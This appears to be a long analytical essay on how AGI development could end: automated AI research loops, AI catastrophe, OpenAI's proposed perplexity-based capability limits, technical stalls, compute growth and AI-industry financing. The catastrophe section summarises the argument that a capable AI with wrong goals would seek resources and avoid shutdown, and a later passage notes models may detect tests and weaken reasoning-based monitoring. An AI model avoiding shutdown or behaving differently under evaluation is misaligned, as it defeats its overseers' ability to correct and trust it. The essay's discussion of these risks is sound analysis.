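Recursive self-improvement begins when people use AI for part of their AI research, such as writing code, running experiments or producing training data. This results in a model that is more capable or cheaper to run. Developers give the new model a larger part of the next round of research, and if it is cheaper, they can run more copies of it. If this continues until no part of the research needs a person, AI development will go on without people.

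An AI system can contribute to this loop without changing its own code. Genewein and colleagues distinguish improvements in design from improvements in data and organisation. DeepMind's AlphaZero, for example, reached superhuman strength at chess and Go with a fixed design, by playing against itself and learning from the games. A group of AI systems might also improve by dividing up the work, if specialising frees resources that the group can use to grow.

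The speed of the loop depends on whether AI's contribution grows faster than the research gets harder. Suppose that capability doubles in the first year, and that each later doubling takes r times as long as the one before. The total time for n doublings, in years, is

T = 1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹

If r is one half, infinitely many doublings would fit into two years. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth, and the word "singularity" comes from it. Real systems run into limits long before that point. If r equals 1, growth is exponential, and if r is above 1, growth slows down.

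A small difference in r has little effect at first but a large effect later. Ten doublings take about six and a half years if r is 0.9 and about sixteen if r is 1.1. After three doublings, the two cases are only about seven months apart, which today's measurements could easily miss. Genewein and colleagues also say that the speed of the real loop is hard to predict from its first few rounds.

Those first rounds have begun. Amodei wrote in September that recursive self-improvement was "starting to happen" across the industry, though not yet fully autonomously, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. The same month, Anthropic said Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind these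 figures. OpenAI said in September that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose the research priorities and had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed.

The share of the work that AI does is easy to confuse with how much it speeds up the work. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. METR's estimate for Anthropic implies a larger speed-up, presumably because AI also helps with the work that people lead. By the same arithmetic, automating 90% of the work would allow at most a tenfold speed-up, so the last few tasks that need people limit progress far more than their share suggests.

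Neither company's loop would keep going if the people left. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published figures in November showing that the company's progress in pretraining accelerated steeply in 2026. OpenAI attributes this mainly to long-term research and spending on compute, and only partly to automation, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. OpenAI also says that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. A loop also needs a way to judge which changes are improvements, and METR's tests suggest that models are still poor at designing evaluations.

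Some people doubt that automated AI research can get as far as AGI. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel finds it implausible that automated researchers that can't learn as people do will work out how to build a system that can, a problem people have worked on for most of a century. He also notes that AI companies pay experts to help train models in ordinary office skills one at a time, which would be a waste of money if the companies expected a general learner soon.

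Pachocki's account of mathematics is some evidence against this. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for over a year when an upgraded model began to answer long-standing questions one after another. He thinks people may also have overlooked many simple ideas in deep learning, and that AI could find an "avalanche" of them as soon as 2027. But a proof is much easier to check than a training method, which researchers have to test on a large and expensive model. Patel's objection is weaker than it was in December 2025, but it still applies to research that depends on learning from a few expensive experiments.

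OpenAI and Anthropic both say they do not want full recursive self-improvement. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, strongly oppose gradually handing control to AI. Altman thinks preventing this means guarding against accidental transfers of control as well as deliberate ones. Amodei wants legislation to include speed limits that would prevent full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic has begun with a voluntary 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for such research. Häggström (2026) dismisses this wait as absurdly short in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

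### An AI catastrophe

AI could also end the work by killing the people who do it, or by taking away their power to decide. *Keep the Future Human* gives a standard argument for why this could happen. Nobody knows, even in theory, how to make an AI system reliably care about what people care about. Almost any goal also gives a capable system reasons to acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A capable enough system with the wrong goals would therefore work against people without hating them.

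The usual reply is that developers can do something about this. Scott Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten that today's language models already understand human values quite well, and that training can draw on that understanding. AI systems that are good at safety research may also arrive before any that are too powerful to stop. Alexander puts the chance that the first unstoppable systems would want to eliminate humanity at 20%, or 50% if companies did only as much for safety as ordinary commercial incentives encourage. He admits that he doesn't understand the safety techniques well enough to trust his own optimism, but the gap between his estimates suggests he thinks the outcome depends heavily on what people do.

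Human extinction would permanently end human work on AGI, but it might not end AI development. Alexander expects that an AI system with its own goals would want to pass them on to its successor, and so would keep building AI.

### Stopping at a chosen level

Aguirre would stop development before AGI is reached. He proposes compute caps because he thinks no existing institution could develop AGI without inviting an attack. An uncontrolled system would threaten everyone, and a controlled one would threaten the rivals of whoever controlled it, many of whom have nuclear weapons. He also expects AGI to cause harm even if it works exactly as its owners intend, including mass unemployment and extreme concentrations of power, so better safety techniques alone would not change his mind.

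His argument is strongest if AGI gives its owner a decisive advantage quickly. If AGI takes a decade to spread through the economy, as in Alexander's median case, rivals have time to build their own and less reason to strike first. Rivalry also makes the halt he proposes harder to achieve. He accepts that no competitor will stop alone, so governments would have to impose the halt on companies and agree on it with one another.

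Altman and Brockman would set their limit above human level. In the text they published on 30 November, OpenAI proposes a cap on how far superintelligence may surpass people, because AI far beyond human understanding might also be beyond human control, even if it were perfectly aligned (meaning that its behaviour matched what people intend). Companies would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control of the future by building it.

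Such a limit would produce a series of pauses at most, because it is meant to rise. It could rise as confidence in safety techniques grows and as people become more capable, which they do partly by using AI. Genewein and colleagues faced this difficulty in defining superintelligence. If people may use any tool they can build, they can always keep up by building a superintelligence and using it. Genewein and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing AI with people who have only the technology of 2010. OpenAI doesn't specify in its text which people it means. If it means people with the latest AI tools, the limit could rise as fast as AI improves.

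Altman called the proposal a high-level idea whose details "will matter a lot", in a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). He expects monitoring and alignment to constrain progress first. After that, society would have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do, according to the Greek site InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

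### What a limit would have to measure

Applying OpenAI's limit would require measuring how capable a model is, measuring how capable people are, and testing whether people can still monitor the model. So far OpenAI has proposed a way to do only the first.

Its preferred measure is perplexity, used alongside other evaluations. Models read and write text in small units called tokens, and a model that has just finished pretraining gives a probability to every token that might come next. The logarithm of perplexity is the average surprise at the tokens that actually follow:

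log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ), with n = N

Here N is the number of tokens in a test text, and each p is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. A model that always split its probability equally among ten tokens, including the correct one, would have a perplexity of 10, and perfect prediction would give a perplexity of 1.

Pachocki's figures put several models and abilities on this scale. The middle column converts the figures to perplexity, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

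| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4, which could reason usefully in steps |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.2 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | The model that began answering long-standing mathematical questions |
| 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | Further abilities that OpenAI expects but can't name |

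One advantage of basing a limit on perplexity rather than compute is that perplexity reflects better algorithms as well as larger data centres. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a fixed cap on training compute allows 27 times as much effective training after three years, unless someone keeps lowering it. Companies can also compare perplexity results if they use the same test text. Microsoft scored its own base model at 0.819 on OpenAI's data, close to the score of the model underlying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* (2026). But companies normally use different data and divide text into tokens differently. InfoCom also reports that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code.

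A more serious weakness is that perplexity doesn't capture anything a model gains after pretraining. According to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*, Pachocki himself lists this among its problems, since step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without changing its score. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's scores hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Yet on the test Sarma and colleagues describe, which is based on human intelligence, GPT-5 did about twice as well as GPT-4. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's perplexity would have allowed nearly all of that improvement.

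Regulators would also have trouble deciding where to put the thresholds. OpenAI did not know in advance which abilities would appear at which score, and it says it may not be testing for the next ones. No model can predict text perfectly, so the lowest possible score is above zero, but nobody knows what it is. If it were 0.60, a fall from 0.80 to 0.70 would remove half the avoidable error, and a further fall of 0.05 would remove half of what was left. Equal drops in the score could therefore correspond to larger and larger gains in ability.

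No point on the scale corresponds to human-level ability. A model can predict the next token better than any person and still be unable to do most people's jobs, so a limit "relative to people" would have to rely mainly on the other evaluations. Using those would revive the disputes over what counts as AGI, and a company's permission to continue would depend on the outcome.

Thresholds would be of little use without the monitoring test. Researchers can now often follow what a model is doing by reading the reasoning it writes out as it works. Brockman expects this to become less effective as models do more of their computation without writing it down. Pachocki suggests companies should have to develop a successor to this kind of monitoring before they pass the first limit. But the proposal does not specify the milestone, how anyone would measure it, or who would check, as Reuters noted in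 a report relayed by International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Pachocki also expects models to become better at recognising tests, so a good result might show only how a model behaves when it detects one.

Finally, a limit on each model would not limit how many copies a company runs. If Genewein and colleagues are right that enough fast copies of a human-level system could amount to superintelligence, a company could reach it without crossing a perplexity threshold. Preventing that would also require a limit on the compute used to run models. Aguirre's proposal includes such a limit, but OpenAI's does not mention one.

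## A technical stall

AI development could stall before anyone reaches AGI, even if developers keep their funding and remain free to work. People who expect this mostly give one of four reasons: current models learn too slowly from experience, language models are the wrong design, compute can't keep growing as fast as it has, or no computer could learn human-level intelligence in a practical amount of time. A shortage of compute alone would only delay AGI, but if the fourth reason is correct, no amount of spending would produce it.

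### Learning from experience

AI systems usually need far more practice than people do. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019 after learning from 971,000 games between people and then playing against itself for the equivalent of about 60,000 years. A professional who had played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have had about 23 years of practice, roughly 2,600 times less.

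This matters little where practice takes few resources, because one copy of a system can practise and pass the skill on to all the others. Genewein and colleagues think that models could also make up for a shortage of human data by learning from their own actions, in simulations and in the real world.

It matters more for work that leaves few records and takes a long time to practise. Therapists rarely record sessions, for privacy reasons, and companies don't publish transcripts of their negotiations. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours (2025) contrasts making an accurate diagnosis, which AI can already do, with guiding a patient through six months of treatment and responding as their needs change.

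In 2025 some sceptics went further and asked why language models, after reading so much of what people have written, had not produced one correct new idea in any field. The premise of that question now looks false. Genewein and colleagues list several mathematical results that AI produced in 2026, including a proof that solutions to one version of the equations of fluid flow can break down in a finite time. Not all of these results have been independently checked, but it would be surprising if every one were wrong. They are all in mathematics, though, where AI systems can practise easily.

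A better test would be to give a model a job for which nobody had collected training data and see whether it improved over its first few months as a new employee would. If models kept failing this test while improving at everything developers train them on, the sceptics would have a strong case. The unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, on which GPT-6 Astra did well, are a small version of this test, but learning a puzzle game falls far short of learning a job.

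### The wrong design

Yann LeCun, who pioneered the type of neural network used to recognise images, thinks language models are a dead end. He left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist in November 2025 to found AMI, a company trying a different approach. In April 2026, he told an audience at Brown University that hundreds of billions of dollars depend on language models reaching human-level intelligence, an idea he called "complete BS" (Brown University, 2026).

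His main argument is that text contains too little about the physical world. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports his claim that a four-year-old has learned more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot has from all the text online. A rough calculation makes this at least plausible. A child of four has been awake for about 17,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain two megabytes a second, that comes to about 120 trillion bytes. This equals 30 trillion tokens of text at four bytes each, which is roughly what developers use to pretrain a large model. But the number of bytes is a poor measure of how much there is to learn from them, because most of what the eyes send is repetitive, and children born blind learn to reason well with far less data.

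LeCun wants to build "world models", which predict the state of the world after a given action. A system with a good world model could compare actions before choosing one. It would learn from video, sound and other sensor data. Too much of the detail in a video is random for a network to predict every pixel, so in LeCun's design the network predicts a compressed description of what comes next.

In May 2025 LeCun said that people would not reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs" (large language models), as Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* records. The best reply is that companies also use reinforcement learning and give models software tools and ways to store notes, so he could be right about pure language models without current development stalling. He also concedes that the models are becoming really good at writing code, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’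 AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. Much of AI research is writing code and running experiments, so language models might help people find the design he thinks is missing.

LeCun has offered robots as a test of his view. He said in July 2026 that language models are "completely useless" with real sensor data, and that this is why nobody has a domestic robot or a car that can drive itself anywhere, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026). If a robot built around a language model could do housework in unfamiliar homes, he would be wrong. If such robots kept failing and one with a world model succeeded, he would look right. But a system could do most intellectual work, and so count as AGI, without being able to load a dishwasher. Slow progress in robotics would therefore support his view of intelligence without showing that AGI is far away.

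### Slower growth in compute

The compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), but it almost certainly can't keep growing that fast for much longer. Some of the growth has come from training runs getting about 1.4 times longer each year. Epoch AI expects runs to reach about nine months around 2027, after which longer runs would stop making economic sense. Without that contribution, compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year.

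The supply of chips is a tighter limit. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. The leading developers have increased their compute faster than the supply has grown by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started with 20% and quadrupled their compute each year while the world's total tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. To keep quadrupling after that, the whole industry would have to more than double its spending every year. Doubling alone would take spending from $1 trillion in 2027 to $8 trillion in 2030, around 7% of current annual world output. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to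 speed up economic growth dramatically.

Larger projects also take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates about half a year to buy tens of thousands of chips, one to two years to build a data centre, and four to five years to build an advanced chip factory. Investors want to see returns from one stage before paying for the next, so each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of waiting. On this estimate, one company's stock of compute would reach a trillion dollars around 2035 instead of 2030. The predicted slowdown had not appeared by 2026. OpenAI's compute spending had been growing about 2.2-fold a year, but the company's president testified that it would triple in 2026, to $50 billion.

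The philosopher Toby Ord wrote in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026) that he expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He points out that AI's steady gains have come from exponentially growing inputs, and he thinks the cheapest increases are nearly over. Suppose a company spends 1 unit of compute on pretraining and 0.1 on reinforcement learning. Increasing the reinforcement learning tenfold would less than double the total, from 1.1 units to 2, but a second tenfold increase would raise it to 11. Ord thought in February that companies had roughly these two steps left.

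Slower growth in compute could also slow the discovery of better algorithms, because researchers need compute for experiments. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, build a model in which the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms, and efficiency improves only as fast as experimental compute allows. If training and experiments keep constant shares of the total, this gives

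growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of compute

where c is a constant. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves that of the time horizon. Using OpenAI's own spending forecasts, under which growth slows around 2028, the model gives a month-long time horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80% success rate the same milestone comes seven years late. As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share a training method. The time horizon rose with compute roughly as the theory requires, with some levelling off among the largest models.

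Progress since then has been much faster than the model predicted. At the rate reported in November 2026, a month-long time horizon would arrive in spring 2027, two years earlier than even the forecast that assumed no slowdown. The doubling time has fallen from about seven months to 3.6. For the formula to hold, compute would have had to grow more than twentyfold a year instead of fivefold. Epoch AI's figures show no growth near that rate, although they are sparse for the newest models.

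A change in training method probably explains much of the difference. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests into one score, has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 a year for models without this training.

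This supports the main reply to Ord in *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, which is that developers have twice found something new to scale and may do so again. It also points out that if spending on AI stopped growing as a share of the economy, better algorithms and chips would still multiply effective compute by ten every 1.6 years. But the recent gains in algorithms came when compute for experiments was growing very fast, and they may not continue at that rate in a slowdown.

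Even the pessimists mostly describe a delay. *Slowdown After 2028* calculates that if current methods fall short, repeating the progress of the roughly six years after ChatGPT's release could take 20 to 25 years. Epoch AI sees no reason to expect a "wall" in 2029, because companies that held their spending flat would still add chips every year. Growth in compute will probably slow before 2030. If scores at a fixed cost per task then rise more slowly, Ord will have been right. If they keep rising at the old rate, better methods or automated research must be compensating for the slower growth in compute. The cost has to stay fixed because companies can otherwise hide a slowdown by spending more on each answer.

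### Proofs that AGI is impossible

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove that no one can build human-like AI in any practical amount of time by training it on data. ScienceBlog's *Team claims human-level AI is impossible* quotes the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij, who led the group, using the word "impossible".

In the proof, an engineer can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and what people did in them. She has to find a program of limited length that chooses a human-like response noticeably more often than chance. The proof links her task to a problem that computer scientists already consider intractable. In that problem, the solver sees a set of questions with yes-or-no answers and knows that either some short program gets every answer right or no short program does noticeably better than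 guessing. The solver has to say which is true. If the engineer had an efficient method of learning, she could run it on these questions and see whether the resulting program beat guessing. That would solve the intractable problem efficiently, so no such method can exist.

Guerzhoy (2024) found the mistake in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. The proof's last step needs a method that can learn from any data a computer could efficiently generate, but the engineer's method only has to work on human behaviour, which is highly structured. A person's chess moves, for instance, nearly always follow the rules of chess. If the proof were sound, it would also show that computers can't learn to tell dark pictures from light ones, or to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection. A neural network classified those photographs well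 in 2012.

Guerzhoy does not claim that AGI is possible. Someone might still repair the proof, but they would have to define human behaviour mathematically and then show that it is hard to learn even for a system whose design suits the task. The existing proof gives almost no reason to expect current methods to stall, though a repaired one would be strong evidence that they will. Failed attempts to build AGI would not establish the proof's conclusion, since they could fail for many other reasons, but a working AGI trained on data would refute it.

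### Barriers that have fallen

Several tests that once looked like barriers to AI have since fallen, sometimes within months.

| Test | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a set of competition problems | 6.9% in 2021 | 50.3% in June 2022; 94.8% on a 500-problem sample in September 2024 |
| ARC-AGI-1, visual puzzles that each have their own rule | 5% in mid-2024 | 75.7% in December 2024, or 87.5% with 172 times the compute |
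| ARC-AGI-3, games without instructions | Below 1% in March 2026 | 62.7% in September 2026, on the standard set-up |

"Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" warned in 2021 that larger models alone would not be a practical way to solve its benchmark. This was partly right, because later gains also depended on mathematical training data, written-out reasoning and reinforcement learning. But anyone who took this as a forecast that AI would stay bad at mathematics was wrong within 15 months. François Chollet, who created the first ARC test, has argued that current methods need new ideas, and reasoning models were arguably one such idea.

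Passing a test shows that one obstacle was not permanent, but the remaining obstacles may be of a different kind. All three tests have answers that a computer can check, so reinforcement learning suits them. Ord thinks that benchmarks have therefore become less representative of what models can do elsewhere since reasoning models appeared. None of the three tests measures whether a system can learn a job over several months, or do so at a cost anyone would pay.

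### Recognising a stall

People have already announced one stall that didn't happen. *Is AI progress slowing down?*, by Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, describes how three news organisations reported in late 2024 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all run into problems with their next models, and how many people in the industry changed their minds about scaling. The reports had some basis, since OpenAI's perplexity scores, which track pretraining, barely moved for almost three years after GPT-4. But the first reasoning models were already out, and overall progress was speeding up even though progress in pretraining had nearly stopped.

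The opposite mistake is also possible, and noise makes both more likely. Suppose ability rises by 14 points a year on an index and each score has a standard error of three points. The difference between two scores can easily be off by eight points, which is more than the seven points of real progress in six months. Six months without a measured gain would therefore be weak evidence of a stall. A full year without one would be harder to blame on noise, but if progress halved to seven points a year, it would take more than a year to be reasonably sure of the slowdown.

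Tests also stop measuring progress well as models approach full marks. If a model's odds of answering correctly triple every year, its score goes from 50% to 75%, then 90%, 96% and 99%. The model is improving steadily, but its scores seem to plateau. Questions with wrong answer keys make the curve flatten sooner. Stanford HAI warns that AI is improving faster than the tests that measure it, so new tests have to replace old ones, which makes scores hard to compare across the change.

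A flat year could also be a gap between generations of models. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, and a large training run can take many months more. Several companies might be waiting for new data centres at once. They might also have better models they haven't released, as Anthropic did when METR assessed its progress.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* looks for changes in the rate of progress using four measures, including Epoch's own index, METR's time horizons and a combined mathematics score. Using several measures together could also help detect a slowdown, but measures weighted towards mathematics and software could all keep rising while progress on other work stopped. The most convincing sign of a real plateau would be several companies finishing much larger training runs and seeing little improvement at the same cost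 per task, on new tests where much higher scores were still possible. Even then, outsiders might need a year or two to be confident, and they would know only that current methods had stalled.

### From a stall to an end

Researchers who lose faith in a method often try another before giving up on the goal. LeCun thinks language models will fail, so he raised $1.03 billion to pursue a different route to human-level intelligence. That is about 1/800 of what the five biggest spenders expect to spend on capital projects in 2026. If investors also lost faith in language models but did not move their money to the alternatives, work on AGI could continue at a tiny fraction of its present size.

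The outcome of CFG's plateau scenario depends on whether a new method arrives in time. After a long slowdown, the leading company makes a last attempt, using five times the compute of any earlier public model and a new mixture of next-word prediction and reinforcement learning. In one version, the gains are modest and investors leave. They start to come back the following year, but to companies with practical products. In the other version, the method works, and a rival matches it within four months. Because the same stall precedes both outcomes, no one could judge from its length and depth alone whether the effort was over.

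Researchers would also have to stop believing that AGI was worth pursuing. 80,000 Hours noted in 2025 that many people who dismiss the idea of imminent AGI still expect it within a couple of decades, which is soon enough to justify working through a long stall. During the AI winters, when both funding and confidence collapsed, a few researchers kept working on neural networks.

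## Loss of money, chips or electricity

AGI development could also stop while its methods were still working, if developers ran out of money or could not get enough chips and electricity. AI research lost much of its funding in the 1970s and again after 1987, and recovered both times. It has never faced a long interruption in its hardware supply, but it now depends more heavily on a few factories than ever before.

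### Who pays for the work

Customers pay developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic to use their models, and investors cover the rest of the developers' spending. The developers rent much of their compute from companies that own data centres, mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. These companies buy chips from Nvidia or design their own, and they pay with a mix of borrowed money and profits from their older businesses. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the chips. Data centres take so long to build that their owners have to spend the money before they know what developers will be able to pay.

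Some of the figures for this chain are more reliable than others. US rules require the annual accounts in a prospectus such as Anthropic's to be audited, but not figures for part of a year. OpenAI is still private, so most of what outsiders know about its finances comes from reporters' unnamed sources. The company figures below come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026), Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026) and Fakti.bg's *OpenAI Faces Financial Difficulties* (2026), which relays reports by The Information and the Financial Times.

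| Figure | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue, 2025 | $4.59 billion | Annual accounts (audit required) |
| Anthropic's operating loss, 2025 | $8.06 billion | Annual accounts (audit required) |
| Anthropic's revenue, January to September 2026 | $33.2 billion | Company statement (no audit required) |
| OpenAI's revenue, 2026 | $35 billion | Forecast, from unnamed sources |
| OpenAI's net use of cash, 2026 | $45 billion | Forecast, from unnamed sources |
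| OpenAI's operating loss, July to September 2026 | $13.5 billion | Press report |
| Capital spending by five large companies, 2026 | Up to $828 billion | The companies' own plans |

Anthropic can now almost fund itself. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that the company's operating loss shrank to $693 million in the first half of 2026 and that its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used. Its net loss for those six months was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was a non-cash accounting charge, recorded because notes that convert into Anthropic shares had become more valuable.

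On 19 November Anthropic completed the largest initial public offering in history, raising $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares ended the day 17% above the offer price, even though American share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). Six technology companies, including Google, Amazon and Nvidia, bought or backed another $26 billion of shares in a private sale. Mowshowitz estimated that Anthropic had $131 billion in cash before these sales, so it should now have roughly $235 billion. That is more than three times what it has promised to spend in the year to September 2027, but about a quarter of its total commitments.

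OpenAI depends much more on investors. In February it expected to use $25 billion in cash during 2026, and it now expects to use $45 billion. It still had over $100 billion at the end of September. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects to use another $40 billion in 2027, with revenue of $105 billion, three times this year's. If revenue only doubled, to $70 billion, and costs stayed as planned, OpenAI would use $75 billion in 2027 and have little left by the end of the year.

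OpenAI would presumably cut its spending before then, but it may not be able to count on new money. It lowered the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and had raised only about $15 billion, according to Financial Times reporting cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI revoit ses chiffres à la hausse* (2026). It has also put off selling shares to the public until 2027.

### How a fall in investment would spread

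Lenders now pay for a large part of the expansion. The Bank of England estimates that the biggest data-centre owners (hyperscalers) will issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is more than double the 2025 figure and about 8% of all the bonds that companies with good credit ratings will issue. Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* puts the hyperscalers' total exposure at over $4 trillion, including commitments that do not appear on their balance sheets.

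The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls this financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". In Anthropic's private share sale, for example, Nvidia and Google invested in a company that will spend much of its money on chips and data centres, some of them theirs. If demand for AI disappoints, they lose sales and the value of their Anthropic shares at the same time. Nvidia also guarantees some obligations of other companies in the supply chain, so it could have to pay out just as its own sales fell.

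Contracts may also give less protection than their size suggests. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for compute until May 2029, which would come to as much as $45 billion. But either side can leave with 90 days' notice, according to InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude*. A lender can therefore treat only three months of payments as secure income for SpaceX, and Anthropic can be sure of the compute for only that long.

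By December 2026 investors were still funding AI but had become more selective. Some private credit funds, which lend outside the banking system, were turning down data-centre deals because they doubted the credit quality. Two Australian data-centre companies had suspended their share sales in October. The Information, publisher of *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026), also reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates for chips. Yet Anthropic sold more shares than planned, at a higher price, in the same weeks that investors were hesitating over OpenAI. Investors therefore seem to have been choosing between developers more than losing faith in AI.

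In October 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated how a sharp fall in AI investment would affect the world economy. In its scenario, disappointing productivity or profits trigger the fall, and asset prices drop steeply. *IMF flags risks from AI slump, West Asia war and rising debt* (2026) reports that by 2028 world output is 1.1% lower than it would otherwise have been, and American output is 1.8% lower. An IMF official thought even this was unlikely to amount to a global recession. The Chinese summary in 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026) gives a loss of up to 1.3 percentage points from world growth in 2028, possibly because it refers to one year's growth rather than total output. The IMF has not said how likely the scenario is.

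Spending on AGI would fall much further than total output. But a world with 1.1% less output could still afford the work, so the effect on AGI development would depend on whether anyone still wanted to fund it. The AI winters are the best evidence of how disappointed funders behave.

### The two AI winters

The first winter began when the governments that paid for most AI research decided they had got too little for their money. In 1973 Britain's Science Research Council published a review by James Lighthill, a mathematician from outside the field. Lighthill saw some value in industrial automation and in computer models of the brain, but little in the work meant to connect them, such as building general-purpose robots. His main technical objection was the "combinatorial explosion". A program with ten options at every step faces ten billion possible sequences after ten steps, so methods that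 solved small problems failed on real ones. The council withdrew most of its support, and AI research survived at only a few British universities, including Edinburgh.

The US Defense Department's research agency, now called DARPA, had given AI laboratories large grants with few conditions. A 1969 law required military research to have a direct military purpose, and the agency became more demanding. In the mid-1970s it ended a speech-understanding programme that had cost about $3 million a year. Researchers continued with narrower projects, including programs that diagnosed infections using rules taken from doctors.

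Those programs led to the recovery. Around 1980 companies began to buy "expert systems", which applied hundreds or thousands of such rules to a business problem. Japan then announced a large national programme in advanced computing, and other governments feared falling behind. In 1983, ten years after Lighthill's report, Britain started a £350 million computing programme that included AI.

The second winter began when the market for Lisp machines, worth about half a billion dollars, collapsed. Many expert systems ran on these expensive computers, which were built for the main programming language of AI, but by 1987 ordinary workstations could do the same work for much less. Expert systems were also proving hard to maintain, because every new rule could conflict with old ones, and they made absurd mistakes on cases nobody had foreseen. DARPA's new managers cut its AI funding sharply in the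 late 1980s. By one common count, over 300 AI companies had closed, gone bankrupt or been sold by the end of 1993.

Work on AI continued throughout, often under names such as "machine learning" that did not remind funders of past promises. In the 1990s banks used LeCun's neural networks to read cheques. Commercial uses of AI multiplied again within about ten years of the Lisp machine market's collapse, but neural networks did not become the field's main method until after 2012, 25 years after the collapse.

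These figures cover single programmes and markets, so they can't be combined into a percentage fall for the whole field. In both winters, funders left after the methods had disappointed them and came back when a method started to produce something useful. Investors did not abandon a technology that was still improving quickly in either winter.

### What has changed since

In 1973 a few officials could end most AI research in a country. To do that today, they would have to persuade several rich companies, thousands of investors and many paying customers. Anthropic alone had more than 11,900 customers who each spent at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026.

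If a developer lost its funding, its revenue would be more likely to keep the company in business than to keep its AGI research going. If Anthropic had bought only the compute it needed to serve customers in the first half of 2026, its operating loss of about $0.7 billion would have become a profit of about $5.8 billion. A company whose lenders were pressing it for money would be tempted to cut the training of new models first. Competition discourages this, because customers would move to developers that kept improving their models. But if every developer lost its funding at once, they could all cut back without losing customers to each other, and the AI industry could be profitable while barely working on AGI.

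Revenue also depends partly on the boom, because any customers funded by investors would spend less in a crash. Five customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and nearly half came through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Revenue does not cover planned growth either. At its third-quarter rate of $17 billion, Anthropic would take in about $68 billion in a year, slightly less than the $70.7 billion it has promised to spend by September 2027, and it would also have to pay its staff.

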